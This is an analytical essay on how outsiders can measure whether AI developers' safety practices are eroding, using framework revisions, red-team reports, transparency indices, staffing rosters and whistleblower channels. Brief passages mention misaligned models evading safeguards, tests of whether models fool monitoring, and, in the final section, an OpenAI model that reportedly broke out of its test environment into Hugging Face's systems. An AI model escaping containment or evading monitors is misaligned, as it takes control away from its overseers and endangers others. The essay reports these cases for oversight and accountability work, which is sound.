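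The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, argues that companies have backed away from requiring adequate safety measures before they release systems, and now plan to release them even if they are demonstrably unsafe.

If learning were the only reason developers changed their early commitments, they should have found some too lax and others too strict, and changed them in both directions. The 75% figure is therefore evidence against learning as the whole explanation, but only weak evidence, because companies may have promised too much at first and many of the corrections for laxity may be among the 173 additions.

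The details of a change are often more informative than the totals. A change more plausibly reflects learning if the developer cites evidence that the old rule did not work and replaces it with another safeguard. Timing matters too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework that omitted the thresholds. That order of events is suspicious, although companies also change drafts for innocent reasons.

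A company can weaken a promise without weakening its practice. OpenAI dropped its firm commitment to outside access in 2025 without announcing the change, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked the company first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. The observer should record the lost commitment in the baseline, because OpenAI could now reduce that work without breaking a promise. The observer should record a decline in testing only if the testing itself declines.

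Silence about a weakening is also poor evidence against a particular company, because developers don't fully announce most weakenings. A change in a company's own rate is more useful. Google DeepMind's strict rate fell from 75% in September 2025 to 48% in April 2026, a difference of about two standard errors, so its reporting probably improved. Anthropic's rose from 56% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026, but that rise could easily be chance.

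### Vague wording and long documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks between 8% and 34% of the available marks, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each point from any of the twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could write much better frameworks using ideas the industry already has. The scores go out of date quickly, and Anthropic's is for a policy of May 2025 that the company has since replaced. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

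Many of the low marks were for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company do almost anything without breaking its word. For example, Google DeepMind once wrote that its argument that a model was safe "will be updated through red-teaming", but later changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

An observer can check for vague commitments by writing down, before the next model comes out, what the developer would have to do to break each one. "We will test every new model for biological risk before release" is specific enough, because a release without the test would break it. If the observer can't think of anything that would break a commitment, it counts as untestable.

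Counting untestable commitments separately also keeps a longer document from being mistaken for a stricter one. For example, a developer might replace a framework of 40 commitments, 10 of them untestable, with one of 60 commitments, 35 of them untestable. The total rises by half, but the number of testable commitments falls from 30 to 25.

Length does not make an account of changes more informative either. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, and its strict silent rate was 67%. Google DeepMind's account of its April 2026 revision was only 358 words but listed six items, and its rate was 48%. Across the eight revisions, Zhu found that the silent rate was lower when an account listed more items, while the account's length made much less difference. Eight revisions are too few to estimate either effect precisely.

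The most useful account of a policy revision is a *redline*, a copy of the new text that marks every change. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February 2026 revision that dropped its pause commitment. Zhu traced only one redlined revision in full. Its redline showed all five material changes, but a reader with only the change log and version history would have missed or misunderstood two.

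California and the European Union both require less than this. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a change log that states how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both with a general description. The strict silent rate was 60% across three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% across five revisions afterwards, so there is no sign yet that the law has made accounts more complete.

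### What to record from a red-team report

Red-team results, whether in a separate report or a system card, can look better from one model to the next because the testers did less. The observer therefore needs to record what the testers did as well as what they found.

The record should begin with the name of every test, because a developer may leave out a test on account of its result. Suppose last year's system card gave results for eight safety tests, averaging 70 out of 100, and this year's gives six, averaging 75. If the new model scored 40 on each of the two missing tests, its average over all eight would be 66, a loss of four points instead of a gain of five. An observer who can't find the missing results should compare only the six tests that appear in both cards.

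None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm. This is evidence of a safety deficit, but not of erosion unless a company used to run such trials.

The observer should next check *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities. Testers may give the model tools, allow it many attempts or test a version trained without refusals. The observer should note which of these they did and, if possible, how many attempts they allowed. A model that solves a dangerous task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If a developer cuts the number of attempts, its reported results could therefore improve even though its models are no safer.

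The record should include who the outside testers were, who paid them and whether they could publish. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about their testers' financial ties, links to the company's governance and dependence on its business. Its reviewers thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence by paying them. A tester who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient, but payment doesn't prove bias, since serious testing costs money. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

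Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that details of safeguards could help attackers, or misaligned models, evade them. It suggests publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. An observer can then record whether the developer admits that it withheld something, and who has seen the withheld material. It is a bad sign if a company stops giving the full report to an outside body.

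Charnock and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they test the safeguards on models that their own staff use, such as whether testers tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. They cite a METR researcher, David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Counting reported weaknesses would make Anthropic look worse than a company that allowed no such test and so had none to report.

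The last thing to record is how much time the testers had. If it takes them ten days on average to find a particular serious flaw, and they are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that they miss it in $t$ days is

$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-t/10}.$$

Testers will miss the flaw 25% of the time in a two-week test and 61% of the time in a five-day test, so shortening the test would more than double the chance of a clean report on the same model. Where a report gives no dates, the observer should enter "unknown" and ask the testers for them.

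### When silence is bad news

Economists have an argument, now called *unravelling*, for treating silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Five hypothetical developers have safety testing that deserves 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and the public knows this. If all five stay silent, the public assumes that each deserves the average, which is 50. The developers with 70 and 90 points therefore do better by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, and the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 points stays silent, and the public can infer from this that it is the worst.

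The process stops early if publishing harms the developer enough. Suppose a developer that publishes loses the equivalent of 15 points, because the results might help attackers or people suing the company. The developer with 30 points would be left with 15 if it published, but the public would credit it with 20 if both it and the worst developer stayed silent. So it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

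The argument fails completely where nobody expects disclosure. If customers and officials don't notice silence or reward openness, even the developer with 90 points gains nothing by publishing, and the unravelling never starts. DeepSeek and Alibaba are close to this position, because Chinese regulators ask mostly about content and the companies' domestic competitors publish no safety frameworks either. The lack of a published framework is therefore only weak evidence about either company's safety practices.

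When a company fails to publish something it promised, outsiders have more reason to suspect that it had little to publish or that the results were poor. Z.ai and the French developer Mistral both promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but neither had one by June 2026. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a system card, according to SaferAI's study.

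A company that stops cooperating may still be fairly open. Anthropic wrote its own report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues compiled the 2025 report from public sources, and Anthropic still scored 11 points higher than OpenAI, which had written its own.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

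| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Returned survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
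| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

The five companies that returned the survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but not answering can also lower a company's score, as it may have done for xAI. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators.

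Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which took it from a C+ to a C in the scorecard, although the report's text still lists it as a C+. That 0.03 drop is close to the effect of one reviewer lowering a company's grade by a full letter in one area, which would reduce its overall score by 0.02 if all seven reviewers graded that area. The Institute does not publish the individual grades, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers disagreed.

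Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on major safety incidents and military use, both affect the grade for current harms, so a company's grade in that area may have changed because reviewers had new indicators to consider. The Institute sets no fixed weights within an area, so each reviewer decides how much the new indicators matter.

The Institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026. On 30 June, xAI published a new safety framework that weakened or removed 24 commitments and strengthened 10, so the D for xAI's framework applies to a version that xAI had replaced before the index came out.

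### The fall in the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies it covered changed. But seven of the nine companies covered in both editions also scored lower, and the average for the nine fell by about six points.

Part of those six points comes from how the researchers gathered information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. In the 2025 edition, reports that Wan and colleagues compiled scored about half as much as reports that companies wrote, partly because companies can release new information in their own reports. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, scores fell by only about two points on average, although five of the seven scored lower.

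The indicators changed as well. Of the 100, 55 were new and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and some of these revised versions were stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

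The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped publishing something they used to publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed how much text it trained its model on, and OpenAI had named its cloud provider, but neither did so in 2025. These omissions make the companies less transparent but reveal almost nothing about safety. A more relevant example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described how the company detected misuse and warned, suspended or banned offenders. Its card for the later model o3 contained much less about enforcement. OpenAI may have been enforcing its rules as strictly as before, but outsiders had less information to check.

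Mistral lost a point because its flagship model no longer had open weights. The change limited what outsiders could test but gave Mistral more control over misuse, so it shouldn't count as a decline in safety practice.

Some disclosures also improved. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their models found that 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't form a trend, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies disclosed their protections for the first time because the index's questions covered them.

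## Tracking hiring, departures and safety teams

Safety work requires staff, and outsiders can often find out who they are. Staffing is harder to fake than a written promise because recruiting a good team of researchers takes months. But it measures the effort a company puts into safety rather than the results, since managers can ignore a team whatever its size.

### Building a roster

Most of the evidence on safety staffing comes from job adverts, professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, the author lists of safety papers and system cards, and news of departures and reorganisations. Each of these sources misses some people. Adverts don't show internal transfers, and many people update their profiles late or never. Papers appear months after the work, and a company that publishes less safety research will seem to have lost staff who are still there. The press mostly covers well-known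 people at well-known companies.

An observer can combine these sources into a roster of named people and check each quarter whether each person is still doing safety work, has moved to other work, has left the company or can't be traced. Job titles differ between companies, so the observer needs a written rule for who counts as safety staff. The rule could include anyone who spends most of their time testing for, preventing or monitoring dangerous behaviour in models.

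Two incomplete lists can reveal how much they miss. Suppose papers name 40 of a company's safety staff, profiles show 30, and 20 people are on both lists. The papers found 20 of the 30 people with profiles, or two-thirds. If the lists are independent, the papers probably found two-thirds of the whole team as well, which gives

$$\text{team size} \approx \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60 .$$

The combined roster has 50 names, so it misses about ten of the estimated 60 people. The true number may be higher, because people who publish are probably also more likely to keep a profile.

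The roster and the adverts together give several series to follow.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of staff | Safety researchers divided by all researchers | A change in who counts as a safety researcher |
| Safety share of adverts | Safety posts divided by all research posts | A company may advertise because people left, or stop because it has filled the team |
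| Age of vacancies | Median days that safety posts stay open, compared with other research posts | Some companies keep general adverts open permanently |
| Seniority | Median years of experience; how long safety leaders stay | One departure can move the figure in a small team |
| Reporting line | Number of managers between the head of safety and the chief executive | A short line does not guarantee influence |

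A safety team's share of staff matters because AI companies grow fast. OpenAI's staff grew from about 770 to 1,700 in the year to late 2024. If a safety team had stayed the same size, its share would have fallen by more than half. If the team did as much work as before, this would not be erosion, but the safety deficit might still have grown.

The share of research job adverts that are for safety posts is noisy. If a company had 12 safety posts among 150 research adverts last year and has 15 among 300 now, the share has fallen from 8% to 5%. That drop is only a little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

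Companies occasionally disclose the size of their safety staff themselves. In May 2026, the court in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman heard that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, on teams including guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment and model policy (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). Court testimony is better evidence than a press release because lying under oath is a crime. But to tell whether a later figure shows a decline, readers would need to know who was counted in the 200.

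### What exists for Chinese developers

Job adverts are the easiest source to find. Chinese developers post them on their own sites and on WeChat, and Seed, the AI research arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, lists openings in China, Singapore and the United States, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. Author lists are also useful, and DeepSeek's report on its R1 model even marks the contributors who had left the team.

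Professional profiles are much less complete in China, because LinkedIn closed its mainland service in 2023 and the domestic networks are harder to search from abroad. News of reorganisations often depends on whether a Chinese journalist obtains an internal email. Concordia AI's regular briefs cover some of this news in English.

A data series on safety staffing at a Chinese developer should rely mainly on job adverts and research papers. Comparing countries by their number of public resignations would be a mistake, since a Chinese company may look stable only because people who leave it don't write essays for the press.

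### Four departures in a month

Departures make news when several come close together, but this often happens by chance. Suppose a safety team of 60 loses 20% of its staff each year and replaces them. Twelve people leave in a year, or one a month on average. If they leave independently and at a steady rate, the number who leave in a month follows a Poisson distribution, and

$$P(\text{4 or more}) = 1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.019 .$$

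A month with at least four departures therefore has a chance of about 2%, which sounds like good evidence that something is wrong. But someone who watches five such teams for a year has 60 chances to see one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.019)^{60} \approx 0.68 .$$

There is a 68% chance that at least one team will have such a month, even if nothing has changed at any of them.

Raising the threshold to six departures in a month cuts the chance of a false alarm across the five teams to about 3.5% a year, but if one team's turnover doubled to 40%, the observer would have only an 18% chance of noticing within a year. A threshold of 22 departures in a year catches the same doubling 69% of the time and gives a false alarm about 3% of the time, although the observer has to wait for the year to end.

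These figures assume that one person's departure doesn't make another's more likely, which is often untrue. A leader may start a company and take colleagues along, or a rival may hire half a team. Several employees may also leave together because shares they were granted at the same time became theirs to keep on the same day. If people in the example always left in pairs, the average would still be one departure a month, but the chance of four or more in a month would rise from 2% to 9%. At least one of the five teams would then almost certainly have such a month within a year.

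It is better to count linked departures as one event and find out what links them. Four people leaving for the same start-up is weak evidence of how their old employer handles safety, but if all four leave because managers cancelled the same set of tests, the cancelled tests are much stronger evidence than the number of leavers.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi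 Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report in response.

The two accounts differ mostly on whether the people doing this work still form a team. It is undisputed that senior staff within existing teams took responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to research on self-improving AI, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times report.

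OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That could help, because specialists who work beside a model's developers may notice problems earlier. But they may also find it harder to delay a launch if their own manager wants it to go ahead. Before the *Challenger* launch, managers at Morton Thiokol overruled the engineers who argued against it. Constantin warned in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, though Jain should have it if all the leaders report to her.

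The company's next actions are more informative than its organisation chart. On 18 August, the day of the denial, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some development for two weeks because an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. This was OpenAI's first pause in development over safety. The framework therefore still had some force after the reorganisation.

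A likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 seems about right for the reorganisation alone. Someone who started at a probability of 20% would end between 20% and 33%, before accounting for the pause, which is evidence in the other direction. The next system cards should help settle the matter. If they cover fewer dangers than before, or OpenAI can no longer name anyone responsible for one of those dangers, the critics will have a much better case.

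The OECD's incident monitor had an AI-generated entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), that reported the disbanding as fact. Anyone relying on the database might not have known this was disputed. The entry was dated 16 August, two days before OpenAI's denial. An observer should trace such entries to the original report and mark disputed ones.

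OpenAI had closed safety teams before. The Next Web lists Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026. These closures may all reflect one preference for putting specialists in larger teams, so they may not be separate warnings. The teams also varied in size. Apart from its leader, Mission Alignment had only six or seven people, whom the company reassigned, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The press is also more likely to report a team's closure than the addition of ten people to an existing team.

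### The resignations of 2026

Good people often leave sound employers. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff and 20% leave each year, that is 40 people. If one in 20 of those criticises the company in public, there will be about two critical resignations a year even if its safety practice hasn't changed.

People's stated reasons for leaving are more useful than the number of departures. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior leader in robotics, left OpenAI because of its negotiations with the military, according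 to *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026).

All three had serious concerns, but advertising and military contracts are not evidence that a company tests its models less. The observer should record each leaver's stated reason under a heading such as reduced testing, pressure to release, objectionable uses, general worry about AI, or personal reasons. Only the first two bear directly on whether safety practice is declining. The observer should record dismissals under a separate heading, including those of three OpenAI safety researchers described in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

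If people leave without giving a reason, their reason should stay recorded as "unknown". When many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, their former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his view that the company was not ready for the technology it was building, but he could not speak for all of them (Fortune, 2024).

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 deserves more weight than most departures. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives his reasons, as quoted by TechCrunch.

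Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing its safeguards after it finds problems. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. OpenAI replied that it holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

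Robinson's account is good evidence that an informed insider thought OpenAI's methods were inadequate, but weaker evidence that they used to be better, because the company may always have worked by trial and error.

Outsiders can check some of what Robinson wrote. He said that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. They could search the company's roster for people with that background and repeat the search each year. Hiring 20 of them would be a sign of improvement.

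Critics online said that people who resign from AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is fair, but holding shares can make a critic more credible, because criticising the company may lose them money. Someone who has sold their shares has less to lose. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said that the decision to speak out was his alone.

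### ByteDance's new safety department

In October 2026, ByteDance's Seed announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The Chinese newspaper The Paper described it as the first stand-alone safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier AI lab. Seed was looking for ten researchers and promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

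The department covers dangers that Chinese content rules mostly leave out, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and agents that exceed their authority. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), members of the existing Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team would transfer to the department.

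The transfers make it hard to tell how much safety work ByteDance has added. If 30 people transferred and the company hired 10 more, only 10 of the department's 40 employees would be new to the company. People transferred from the Responsible AI team may be doing the same work as before, while those from the Chat team may be new to safety.

This is still evidence of improvement. ByteDance has put a named person in charge of safety, close to the top of its lab, and has said publicly which dangers the department will address, which few Chinese developers do. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covered nine companies but not ByteDance, so there is little baseline for comparison. An observer could record a provisional improvement now and check a year later whether Seed has filled the ten posts, named its outside testers and published results on biological and chemical misuse.

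In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, then dissolved the team the following May. Such promises deserve caution because they are easy to make and outsiders can't easily see how a company divides its computing power between teams.

### What a headcount leaves out

A company may spread its safety work through its product teams. An engineer who builds a filter for biology questions may have the title "software engineer" and never appear on a safety roster. If OpenAI moved 20 preparedness specialists into other teams to do the same work, a count by team name would show a loss of 20 people that a count by what people do would not.

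AI models now do part of the research at leading developers, so 40 people may run more safety tests this year than 60 did last year. A smaller team is therefore weaker evidence of decline than it used to be. But AI also speeds up work on making models more capable, so safety work can fall further behind even if the safety team becomes more productive. Staffing figures are more useful when compared with output, such as the number of dangers a system card covers or the weeks spent on testing.

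Titles can also mislead unintentionally. In August 2026, two months before Seed's announcement, TechNode (2026) reported that ByteDance had formed a different department for "AI data and safety". The department had grown out of a data team, and the work TechNode described was mostly sourcing, generating, cleaning and checking data for ByteDance's models. Someone who counted departments with "safety" in their names would have recorded a big increase in safety staff.

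### Relabelled posts, empty adverts and silent leavers

A company that wants to look careful can give its existing staff safety titles. Tracking individual employees exposes this. If a company says its safety team has grown from 40 to 70, but 25 of the 30 new members already worked at the company and still publish on the same subjects as before, the real growth is probably closer to five.

It is even easier for a company to advertise safety posts and never fill them. The observer should match adverts to people who later appear in profiles or papers. If a company advertised 30 safety posts over a year and only six new safety researchers have appeared nine months later, the adverts are poor evidence of growth. The company may have tried and failed to recruit, since good safety researchers are scarce, so the observer should also check how many of its other research posts it filled. If it filled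 most of those in the same period, it probably gave safety a lower priority or offered worse terms.

Departures are harder to hide than a lack of hiring, but companies can stop leavers from explaining them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Such agreements make a company look better than it is, and ending them can make it seem to be getting worse. Suppose ten people a year leave a company with serious concerns about safety. If two of them speak publicly while the agreements are in force and six do after the company drops them, public criticism triples although nothing else has changed. The roster should therefore count everyone who leaves, whether or not they speak, and note what each company's exit agreements allowed them to say.

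## Reports from employees and whistleblowers

Employees often learn of a safety problem long before outsiders do. A *whistleblower* is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at work to an internal hotline, a regulator or a journalist. A rise in reports may mean that safety practice is declining, or that more employees think it is safe to speak. Similarly, a company with no reports may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

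### What a count of reports measures

The expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times d \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $d$ the chance that an employee notices a given problem and $s$ the chance that someone who notices it speaks up. The table follows a hypothetical company whose managers either protect people who report problems or punish one of them.

| | Problems | Chance of noticing | Chance of speaking up | Reports |
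|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Second year, with better protection | 60 | 60% | 50% | 18 |
| Second year, after a punishment | 160 | 50% | 5% | 4 |

Better protection raises reports by 80% while problems fall by 40%. After the punishment, reports fall by 60% while problems rise by 60%. Someone who looked only at the number of reports, in the last column, would be wrong both times about whether problems were rising or falling.

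The same model shows how strongly a year without reports indicates sound safety practice. Suppose a developer with sound practice has 20 problems a year, a developer with eroded practice has 100, and employees at each notice half of the problems. If reports arrive independently, the chance of a year with none is $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the expected number of reports that year. The last column assumes a 20% prior probability of erosion.

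| Chance of speaking up | No reports, sound developer | No reports, eroded developer | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of erosion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at both | 37% | 0.7% | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 1% at both | 90% | 61% | 0.67 | 14% |
| 10% at the sound one, 1% at the eroded one | 37% | 61% | 1.6 | 29% |

Silence from employees is reassuring only if they would probably have reported a decline in safety practice. If a company that neglects safety also frightens its staff, as in the last row, their silence is mild evidence that safety practice has declined.

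### Fifteen years of hotline records

The best evidence that more reports can be a good sign comes from American companies outside AI. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2018) studied about 15 years of anonymised records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. Companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in fines. Stubben and Welch conclude that more reports indicate that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not necessarily that there are more problems.

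According to a passage from the study in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*, the companies that used their hotlines least were growing rapidly, had weaker governance or internal controls, or showed signs of manipulating their earnings. Most leading AI developers are growing rapidly, so a small number of reports from one of them would be a poor reason for confidence.

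The study shows a correlation, and good management could explain both the busy hotlines and the lack of lawsuits. The largest group of reports concerned human resources, according to JD Supra's *Report on whistleblower reporting*, and a hotline that handles harassment well may be useless for a complaint about a biology test. NAVEX also sells hotlines, so it benefits from the result. For AI developers, the study is good reason not to treat a rise in internal reports as bad news, but it doesn't show how many reports a safe developer should have.

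### What to observe instead

Outsiders rarely see how many internal reports a company receives. They can more often find out whether the company has a reporting channel and publishes the channel's rules, who receives the reports, how the company protects people from retaliation, whether it discloses outcomes, and what happened to people who used the channel before.

Three indicators in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index cover whistleblowing. For one of them, the Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from international standards. The table also includes one of these criteria, a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

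| Company | What the public can read | Policy score | Separate route for complaints about executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Policy on raising concerns | 5.4 | Yes |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 | None found |
| xAI | A brief statement that protections exist | 1.0 | None found |
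| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics that mentions internal rules | 0.5 | None found |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 | None found |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 | None found |

The Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score, such as Mistral's, may reflect secrecy. EU law requires organisations with at least 50 staff to have an internal whistleblowing channel, according to *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a guide from the anti-corruption research centre U4. Mistral is well above that size, so it should have a channel even if outsiders cannot read the rules.

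None of the three Chinese companies publishes a whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai skipped that part of the Institute's survey. The Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Because there is no evidence that their employees could speak safely, this lack of reports belongs in the second or third row of the table of likelihood ratios. The one Chinese case the Institute describes is discouraging. In 2021, an Alibaba employee complained internally that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, and she went public when the company ignored her. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but later dismissed her too, for "spreading false information", along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case.

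Meta's policy scored fairly well, and Meta was the only company to earn points for training staff to use the system. But the Institute's summary says Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a memoir critical of the company, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Although the case isn't about AI testing, a Meta researcher deciding whether to speak would probably give it more weight than the training.

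Survey answers need checking against the policies themselves. OpenAI told the Institute that it fully protects employees who go to outside parties, a category that included journalists and civil-society groups, but its note on that answer mentioned only government agencies. Its list of people protected from retaliation left out former employees. Its list of concerns that staff may report did not include misleading outsiders about what a model can do, a kind of deception that often only employees could reveal.

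The largest gap is in disclosing outcomes. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly figures on their internal reports, but all nine AI companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Such figures would help show whether a rise in reports comes from greater danger or greater trust. If reports doubled while the share made anonymously fell from 70% to 40%, growing trust would be a likely explanation. A developer could also publish the results of an anonymous survey asking staff whether they can raise safety concerns without fear. This would measure $s$ almost directly. The Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should say they can.

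### Where employees can legally take a report

The law affects $s$ too, because people are more likely to speak if their employer can't lawfully punish them for it. Kodama and Chen set out the Californian and European rules, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compares the federal proposals.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
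|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | California-based staff who assess or manage risk | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| California, general labour law | All California-based employees | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
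| EU, AI Act and whistleblowing directive | People whose contracts fall under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities, including the European AI Office |
| US federal proposals | AI employees; contractors too in one version | Substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, even if legal | Government and internal channels |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Anyone who reports; authorities must keep their identity confidential | Conduct that endangers network security | Cyberspace, telecoms and police authorities |

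SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, which leaves out many serious lapses. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw such an escape and warned the government. An employee in California would have a stronger case if the lapse also broke OpenAI's published safety framework, which would violate SB 53.

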